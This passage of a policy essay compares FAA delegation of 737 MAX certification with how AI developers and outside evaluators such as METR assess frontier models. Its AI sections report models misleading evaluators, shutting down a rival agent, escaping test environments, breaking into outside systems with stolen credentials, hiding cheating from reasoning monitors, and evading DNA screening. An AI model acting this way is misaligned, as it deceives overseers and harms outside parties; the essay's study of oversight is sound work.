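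There was also pressure from the company. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised employees, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it, although reporting was the safeguard meant to protect them. Employees with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages may not represent all authorised employees. The committee writes in one place that 39 percent had "experienced" undue pressure and in another that they perceived "potential" undue pressure, which is a weaker claim.

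The FAA had known about the problem for some time. A settlement with Boeing that took effect in January 2016 closed 13 enforcement cases and investigations. Boeing paid $12 million, and the two most senior people in its ODA unit had to stop advocating for the company. The inspector general also found evidence of undue pressure in the unit while the MAX was being certified, but none of it related directly to the MAX, according to Insurance Journal.

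It is therefore unclear how much the pressure contributed to the crashes. In the 2016 case, colleagues explained the concern away, and the House committee does not describe anyone ordering the employee to keep quiet. The narrow definition of the job may have been as harmful as fear.

### Would a ban on delegation have prevented the crashes?

A ban on designees would have ended the pressure on them but left the other causes in place. Boeing's engineers would still have written the company's showing of compliance under the same schedule, in a programme whose managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The employee who worried about faulty sensor readings in 2016 would have had no official role on the FAA's behalf.

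A ban would not have made Boeing disclose the redesign of MCAS, so FAA engineers checking the paperwork would still have read about the older, weaker version. The FAA's own staff did review Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and they agreed because nobody had told them how powerful the system had become.

A ban might still have helped, because an FAA engineer responsible for MCAS until the end would have had more reason to ask questions about it. The House committee, drawing on the JATR's work, thinks FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls. But the FAA had been responsible for MCAS for several years without learning those details. The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded in February 2021 that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

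An FAA engineer following the agency's rules would also have accepted the wrong assumptions about pilots that Boeing's employees accepted. The four-second figure came from the FAA's guidance. According to the special committee, FAA rules did not require anyone to test MCAS for a mechanical failure combined with a human error.

Banning delegation would have stretched the FAA's staff even thinner unless Congress also paid for a much larger agency. The office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers working across five aircraft families. The JATR counted two technical staff for each family and noted that some were new engineers with limited certification experience. Under a ban, the office would also have had to take on the 79 plans that the FAA had delegated.

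FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists, and a ban would not have addressed this. The House committee describes two cases in which specialists judged that a Boeing design was potentially unsafe and did not comply with the rules, and managers sided with the company. One concerned the rudder cable on the MAX and the other lightning protection on the 787, and neither involved MCAS. Both disputes were inside the FAA, so a government employee made the final decision each time.

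An FAA survey of its aviation safety staff suggests that such cases were part of a wider problem. One respondent said of industry, "They just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 percent of respondents thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the 7,147 people surveyed replied, so the true share could be quite different.

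The FAA's conduct after the first crash is further evidence that a ban would not be a complete remedy. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 accidents over its service life if nobody corrected the software, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The FAA had already told pilots which emergency procedure to follow, and it accepted Boeing's plan to redesign MCAS while the aircraft kept flying. It first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, almost two years after certifying the aircraft, and never finalised the resulting document. The second crash came in March. The FAA was responsible for deciding whether to ground the fleet and had not delegated that decision.

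### What the crashes discredited

The two expert panels that reported first did not blame delegation itself. The JATR held that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is adequately engaged. It found that on the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The panel gave no view on whether the ODA system is a good idea. It recommended more direct FAA involvement in safety-critical areas and open communication between the FAA's engineers and the Boeing employees who act on the FAA's behalf.

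The special committee defended delegation more strongly, calling it "an appropriate and effective tool" and warning that dismantling it could undermine the collaboration and expertise behind aviation's safety record. Its view deserves less weight than the JATR's because its task was to review the process, not to investigate the crashes or evaluate the aircraft, and it described its approach as collaborative. The committee also presented the FAA's decision to keep design approval of MCAS for several years before delegating it as a sign of proper scrutiny. That decision is better evidence that keeping approval achieves little when the people responsible for it have outdated information.

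The official reviews, including those by the special committee and the inspector general, largely agree that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process. The special committee took this to mean that the process needed improving but was basically sound. The House committee saw two crashes of a compliant aircraft as clear evidence that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The JATR's explanation is the most useful of the three. As systems become more complex and interact in unexpected ways, rules cannot cover every situation, so an aircraft can comply with all of them and still be unsafe. Boeing may have been correct when it told its own employee in 2016 that no requirement had been violated.

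The crashes discredited a particular way of delegating. The FAA relied on Boeing's description of what was new to decide which work to keep, and did not reliably find out when that description changed. It delegated more as the project went on and its attention moved elsewhere. The Boeing employees acting for the FAA judged compliance with individual rules and had no clear duty to report anything else. Boeing also controlled most of their contact with the agency.

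The case for using company engineers held up better. The employee who asked about the single sensor did so in December 2015, almost three years before the first crash, when the engineers at the FAA's Boeing office had little idea how MCAS worked. Boeing's staff knew enough to find the flaw, but the FAA needed a way to hear from them.

### How the FAA approved the repaired aircraft

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) shows how differently the agency handled the repaired design. Boeing submitted new software that used both of the aircraft's flight control computers at the same time, and the FAA twice audited how Boeing had developed it. Crews from four airlines took part in simulated emergencies, and pilots from around the world with varied experience of the MAX tried the proposed training. A separate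 board reviewed the changes. Its members came from NASA, the US Air Force and other bodies, and had played no part in the original certification. The FAA itself then made the finding of compliance.

This was closer to what critics of delegation wanted, but Boeing still had influence. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, who had been hearing from whistleblowers since April 2019, reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The original assumption about pilot reaction time had proved wrong. The staff also reported that senior FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

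### The 2020 act and the slow reforms

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept the ODA system and tried to repair several of the faults that the MAX had exposed:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA may not delegate a finding on a critical system until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.
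- The FAA must approve manufacturers' ODA unit members and assign them advisers.
- Supervisors who interfere with an ODA unit member's work face penalties.

The disclosure rule and the check on assumptions would have applied directly to MCAS. Both still depend on the manufacturer to recognise that a system is critical and to be honest about it, although the act adds a penalty for hiding it.

Reform at the FAA moved slowly. The inspector general's 2021 audit concluded that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*) and made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. According to Fierce Sensors, the FAA promised to act on one within weeks and scheduled the other 13 for completion between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. The audit also found that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its members were adequately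 independent, and the auditors doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify serious new risks there.

The inspector general's office still lists two of the 14 recommendations as open, both concerning gaps that MCAS passed through. One is for the FAA to update its rule on changed aircraft to cover new technology in old designs. The other is for formal procedures and records in the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

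The act also required a panel of experts to review how manufacturers' ODAs were working. The panel reported in February 2024, and the FAA accepted all 53 of its recommendations in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit in a way that reduced opportunities for interference. But more than seven years after Boeing's own survey, managers could still retaliate against unit members through their pay or their ranking for layoffs.

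### The door plug and the return of authority

A different kind of failure occurred on 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work. A door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 shortly after the aircraft left Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the aircraft, a 737-9 MAX, about two months earlier. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing.

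MCAS was a fault in an approved design, while the door plug failure came from how Boeing built one aircraft. A type certificate covers the design, and each finished aircraft then needs an *airworthiness certificate*, which confirms that it is safe to operate. In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX and promised to review each new aircraft in person. FAA inspectors therefore certified the Alaska aircraft themselves, but they did not notice the missing bolts, which would have been hard to see once the cabin interior was in place. The FAA's control of this final step did not make up for a weakness earlier in production.

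The FAA then had to decide when to return the task to Boeing. In an October audit of the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the agency had no criteria for returning delegated authority. Without them, the FAA could return authority too early because of commercial pressure, or keep it for years because nobody wanted to take the risk.

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. In September it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. Boeing had lost this authority for the 787 in 2022 because of quality problems. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue the certificates for all new aircraft of both models from 20 July. It explained that inspections over eight months had found comparable production problems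 whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

Alternating weeks was a sensible test because the factory, the models and the workforce stayed the same. A large gap between Boeing's weeks and the FAA's would have suggested that one side was less strict. But Boeing's staff presumably knew which weeks were theirs and could have been especially careful while the FAA was comparing results. Similar results could also mean that both sides missed the same faults, as the FAA had missed the fault with the Alaska door plug. The FAA's announcement gave no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the results matched.

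The trial covered only the last step in building an aircraft. It did not test whether Boeing's unit members and the FAA's engineers would reach the same findings on a new design, which is where MCAS went wrong.

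## Developers' own evaluation staff as the judges

An AI developer's evaluation staff do much the same work as Boeing's unit members. They examine colleagues' evidence about a product their employer wants to sell, and they know that product better than anyone outside the company. But no regulator has authorised them, so they do this work only for their employer.

### How Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5

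Claude Mythos 5 was Anthropic's newest frontier model in the summer of 2026. Its assessment started from the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets thresholds for the abilities Anthropic considers most dangerous, including developing novel biological and chemical weapons and automating AI research. Anthropic changed both of these thresholds between February and August. Staff described the changes and assessed the models in the same document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the policy depends on trust, because the company can rewrite it at any time.

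Staff then test the model, and they review it before the company starts using it internally. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, a Japanese trade-press article, reports some worrying results for Mythos 5. The model misled evaluators and users about the quality of its work, and tried to get around the limits of its test environment. In one experiment, where several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, Mythos 5 shut down a rival. The testers had built these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results do not show how often the model behaves this way in ordinary use.

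Every three to six months, Anthropic combines such results in a risk report on all its models. The August report covers those that existed on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Its longest argument concerns *misalignment*, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, and consists of eight claims. Staff argue, for example, that they have considered the threats that matter, that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, and that severe undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely. They also list ways they could be wrong, such as evaluation awareness being more common than they believe. Claude reviewed the assessment too, though this is hardly an independent check on Claude. Anthropic rated the risk "low", one step higher than the "very low" in its February report.

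Anthropic's leadership holds the final decision. According to thezvi, the policy gives vetoes over major advances in capability to the chief executive, another senior officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. The Trust can also request an external review of a risk report, but thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

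The leadership does sometimes hold a model back. In a reply to a critic, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. He thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead because of the delay.

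The last document, the system card, appears with the model, so outsiders read the evidence after the decision. The full argument about risk can come even later. The August risk report, for example, appeared when customers had been using Mythos-class models for about two months.

The developer also chooses what to compare its model with. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi complained that Google's safety report on its October model compared the model with one older model on some measures and a different one on others, so that the new model always came out ahead.

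### What only insiders can see

The best argument for relying on a developer's staff is that much of what a judge needs to evaluate happens inside the company before release. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and its employees were already working with the most capable one. A tester who waited for a public release would learn nothing about these models' risks while the company was using them.

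Google gave another example in October. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch cheating. A model penalised for admitting in its reasoning that it is cheating may learn to stop admitting it, so Google avoids such penalties. However, Dragan and Popa explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that in one training run, a penalty intended to discourage shortcuts also reached the model's reasoning by accident.

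Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a run in which a penalty reached the model's reasoning. During the run, terms associated with cheating became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of its cheats that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the increase in unmentioned cheats.

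Outsiders could hardly have found this problem. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so nobody outside Google had the resulting model to test. Even a tester with access to the model would have been reassured if they had read only its reasoning. To see the problem, they would have needed to compare the reasoning with the solutions at several points in training and know what the training had penalised.

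The episode is good evidence that a developer's staff can see such things, but weaker evidence that they will always report them. Google chose to publish the result, which supported a policy it already had. Anthropic's August report contains less flattering disclosures. According to thezvi's summary, the company said it had exposed its models' reasoning to similar pressure "quite a lot" and had once run agents without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources.

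Insiders also miss things. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside organisations' real systems, and disclosed them on 30 July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of records. Staff noticed these in August while assembling material for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. They then searched about 481 million records, more than an outside evaluator could easily have searched, and found no others of similar severity.

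Anthropic had an interest in how others understood these incidents. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, although Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later backed away from the letter. The critic Nathan Calvin listed the letter among the company's failings, and Amodei, replying to him, agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better.

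### METR's checks on Anthropic's conclusions

The most detailed public checks on a developer's self-assessment come from METR. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR considered too small and too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

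Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a similar result for METR in October. They worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and its comments led to only minor changes.

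Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they disagreed about why. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

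The reason for the low risk matters because each new model is more capable than the last. A developer could reuse part of the argument for the next model if good safeguards kept the risk low. But if the risk is low only because the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, the argument could fail with the next release, leaving the company dependent on the safeguards and monitoring that METR doubted.

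If METR had been making findings of compliance, which are judgments about the evidence, it would have had to refuse them in both May and October, even though it thought the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Newspaper readers told only that an outside evaluator "agreed" with Anthropic would not know this.

METR had far more access for its November work on the pace of Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's records and what staff told it.

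METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team judged Anthropic to be improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. The estimate rests partly on an index of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well. METR also thought AI caused most of the speed-up, but Anthropic's own staff disagreed among themselves about how much it contributed.

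In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", a doubt it left out of the public version. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

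This difference affected whether the company had reached one of its own thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

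Anthropic's staff had recorded the doubt, but the company left it out of the version it published. Similarly, in October METR formed a worse opinion of Anthropic's monitoring from the internal report than the public evidence supported. Two cases at one company cannot establish a general rule, but in both the staff's written judgement was more candid than the public one. A regulator that receives only the public version misses some of what the staff know.

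The public also saw little of METR's own evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and had the right to say where Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted evidence. It wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

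Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a regulator bound to keep it secret. Anthropic has since agreed to place METR staff inside the company on different terms.

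### Pressure on the staff who judge

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

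The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the researchers' accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said the company did not explain what he had done wrong, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. According to Scripps News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers wrote in an open letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

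OpenAI's research leaders answered in a note reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). They wrote that an investigation had found clear violations of policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns and said the company had never dismissed anyone for that. They also said OpenAI was completing contracts with outside assessors and was still committed to placing them inside the company.

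Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes some evidence that favours OpenAI. Before he lost his job, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but happy that he was allowed to say so. But OpenAI has not said what the further breach of trust was.

Both accounts agree that contact with an outside safety organisation was at least part of the matter. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with one, and OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that. Even if OpenAI was justified, its remaining staff have learned that talking to an outside evaluator can get them fired, and they do not know exactly what the three did wrong. Wang wrote publicly that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

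David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in October. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes his view that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that new rules will not be enough without a change of culture. Robinson's role gives his criticism weight, but it is one former employee's opinion.

Boeing's designees reported similar pressure in the company's 2016 survey, but their legal position was stronger than Korbak's. The designees represented the FAA when they made findings, so the agency could act against an employer that interfered, as it did in its settlement with Boeing.

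An AI developer's evaluation staff have no such protection, because they hold no public authority and owe no duty to a regulator. METR is a private organisation working at OpenAI's invitation, so OpenAI could decide which employees spoke to it and what they could share. No agency had a right to the information, so none had reason to ask why the people supplying it had lost their jobs.

### What California and New York take on the developer's word

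California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the act. It protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so it would not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR as such. His warnings inside OpenAI might qualify, but he would have to show that the danger met the act's test and that the warnings contributed to his dismissal.

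SB 53 relies on developers to assess their own models. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes how it sets its thresholds and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models, which cover part of the period before release. The developer writes all of these documents, and the act does not require anyone to check them against the underlying tests.

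The act sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that fails to publish the documents, reports a serious incident late, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. That is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company these rules cover. The act excuses a mistaken statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

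Anthropic's statement that its research had not yet sped up by a factor of two shows why the rule on misleading statements might be hard to enforce. The statement was literally defensible because the central estimate was just below two. An attorney general would need the private version of the report to see what the company had left out.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California normally allows 15 days. The state attorney general can sue a developer that fails to file a required report or makes false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which could become the kind of body that designees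 report to. Neither New York nor California requires an outside audit, but an Illinois law will from 2028.

Because both laws hold a developer to its own published framework, a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Calvin accused Anthropic of doing something like this by adding, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that had no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and noted that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed. Both could be right, since a company that may have to change its plans quickly has good reason to limit its legal commitments, and the law gives it no incentive to add more.

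### What formal designation would change

If a regulator made some of these employees its designees, their tests might stay the same, but their legal position would change.

The regulator would know which staff were acting as judges and could refuse or remove them. At present a developer decides which of its staff have a say in a risk assessment, and the person responsible for the result may also speak for the company. McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, also publicly defended its redactions. A ban on advocacy like the one in Boeing's settlement with the FAA would require Anthropic to put someone else in charge of making findings.

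Designees would also have a legal duty to the regulator. Because AI developers write most of their own requirements, this duty would have to be broader than that of Boeing's unit members on the MAX, covering safety concerns as well as compliance. Under such a duty, a designee at Anthropic would have had to tell the regulator in August that the company might already have doubled the speed of its research. The regulator would not have had to wait for METR's report in November or depend on Anthropic inviting METR in.

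The third change would be a protected channel to the regulator that the employer could not monitor or route through a manager. It would have to let designees share confidential material, including evidence that a company withholds from the public for the reasons McCandlish gave. Such a channel might also have prevented much of the dispute at OpenAI. Korbak and OpenAI disagree about whether he communicated improperly with METR, and outsiders cannot tell who is right because no public rule stated what he was allowed to pass on. A law that stated what designees may disclose, and to whom, would protect employees who followed it and give the company a clear case against those who did not.

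Designation would not make these employees financially independent. While METR was examining Anthropic's data, the company was preparing for an initial public offering that could be the largest ever. An employee who owns shares in the company and has to decide whether its next model is safe enough to release has a great deal of money at stake, even with a legal duty to the regulator.

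## Outside evaluators: access, time and what they can establish

External evaluators do not work for the developer, so its managers cannot block their promotions or choose them first for layoffs. But the developer still decides which version of the model they test, which documents they read and how long they have. These terms largely determine which conclusions the evaluators can support.

### Three reasons to bring in an outsider

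According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, outside assessments can confirm the developer's result, test the model by an independent method, or supply expertise the developer lacks.

An outside evaluator can check a developer's claims by rerunning its tests, for example when the developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum reports that reruns often reveal small but important problems, such as biased scoring or results that change with the wording of a question. An evaluator can also review a test's design without running it, for example to see whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Or the evaluator can examine the whole argument that leads from the results to the decision to release, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports.

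An evaluator who only reads a developer's documents can miss a mistake in running a test or a safeguard that fails under attack, because the documents describe how tests and safeguards are supposed to work. Rerunning the tests avoids this problem, but the evaluator needs the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model, and developers often cannot or will not supply all of them.

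An evaluator using an independent method decides what to test and how. In computer security, for example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59 percent on Irregular's own set of long hacking scenarios, compared with 27 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models were much closer on shorter, single-skill tasks, partly because both did well on them. An evaluator who ran only the short tasks would have missed most of the improvement.

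When an evaluator supplies expertise, the developer is mainly getting help with its own assessment. A company might ask virologists to design a test its own staff could not write, or hire extra testers before a launch. The Frontier Model Forum says such work focuses less on evaluating claims that a model is safe.

A regulator would need to know which of these jobs an evaluator had done. In the FAA's terms, confirmation comes closest to a finding of compliance, because the evaluator judges the developer's evidence. An independent test produces new evidence that somebody still has to judge. Specialist help is part of the developer's own showing, even though an outsider provides it. System cards often leave these differences unclear. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and that some developers use evaluators without naming them.

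### What each level of access can establish

The nonprofit SecureBio tests how much AI models could help someone misuse biology. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it let SecureBio test the model with its biological content filters switched off. OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" variant that had not learned to refuse dangerous requests. One task was to design genetic sequences that would get past DNA sellers' screening tools. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version intended for launch refused the task outright. The railfree variant found a way past a commercial screening algorithm in the large majority of attempts, although the method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice.

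An evaluator limited to the public product would have recorded a refusal and learned nothing about the model's underlying ability. Refusals also distort scores. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio compared the model with two others that had refused 35 to 90 percent of the questions in two of its tests, so it had to correct the scores for refusals to make the comparison meaningful.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of evaluator access. With *black-box* access, the evaluator sends requests to the model and reads its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. *Grey-box* access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen data. Fine-tuning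 can bring out abilities that ordinary requests do not. *White-box* access lets the evaluator see all the model's internal activity and use more elaborate kinds of fine-tuning.

The table shows roughly what an evaluator could claim at each level.

| Access | What the evaluator can claim | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public product only | What a user could get from the released model | What it could do without its safeguards, and any danger before release |
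| Black-box before release, with safeguards off and reasoning visible | Whether the evaluator's own tests brought out a dangerous ability | Abilities that need more skilled prompting, and behaviour that a rare trigger sets off |
| Grey-box | A more precise estimate of how often the model does something, and a better upper limit on its abilities | Abilities that appear only when testers alter the model's internal activity |
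| White-box, with training records | The best available estimate of the model's limits, and some evidence on whether it is hiding an ability | Whether the company's other models are safe and its staff follow its procedures |

Evaluators need both access to the model and the developer's internal records. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could report the assurance, but an assurance alone gives an outsider no way to check it. Full transcripts of the internal tests would have shown whether a low score came from a weak model or a poor test. Access to the model is still necessary because even complete training records may not reveal a hidden trigger that an evaluator could find by examining the model's internal activity.

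Charnock and colleagues wrote their scheme to clarify what "appropriate" access means in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The Code requires its signatories to give external evaluators such access to models that could pose systemic risks. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), this access should be free of charge. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It provides for evaluators to see training data, test sets and past results where these are relevant to the risk. It also provides for outsiders who monitor a model after release to get the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's reasoning.

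The Code describes three standards that could count as appropriate. "Best practice" is the least demanding, "the state of the art" goes further, and "more innovative" methods go further still. Charnock and colleagues match each to an access level:

- Access Level 1 combines black-box access with limited information. It supports only basic assurance and suits a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
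- Access Level 2 adds grey-box access and more detail about the company's own tests. It suits a model with a significant jump in ability.
- Access Level 3 adds white-box access and the fullest information. It suits a model so much more capable that the release decision depends on the result.

This is the authors' reading of the Code, and they acknowledge that others could read it differently. In January they thought developers could already provide Access Level 2 without serious security risks. They knew of no outside evaluator who had received white-box access to a developer's closed model, though they recommend that level of access for the riskiest models.

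Developers have real reasons to limit access. An outsider who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, and a leaked record of how testers got past a safeguard would help attackers. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry what they learn at one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, logging what evaluators do and having them work on site. Banks and drug manufacturers already let inspectors see confidential material under such rules. A regulator could reasonably ask a developer why a particular precaution would not be enough before accepting secrecy as a reason for refusing access.

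### The four AI Assurance Levels

Even white-box access to one model reveals little about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer usually runs many models at once, including unreleased ones and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly find that the best-known model is well controlled but miss a riskier one that staff use every day. A finding can also go out of date when the developer relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool. The four AI Assurance Levels describe how far an audit rules out such errors.

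**Level 1, limited assurance**, covers a single AI system and typically takes a few weeks. The auditor tests several versions of the model through black-box access, reads some internal documents, interviews a few key staff and otherwise relies largely on what the company says. An audit at this level can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It would miss abilities that need skilled prompting, undisclosed models and anything the company deliberately hid. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level.

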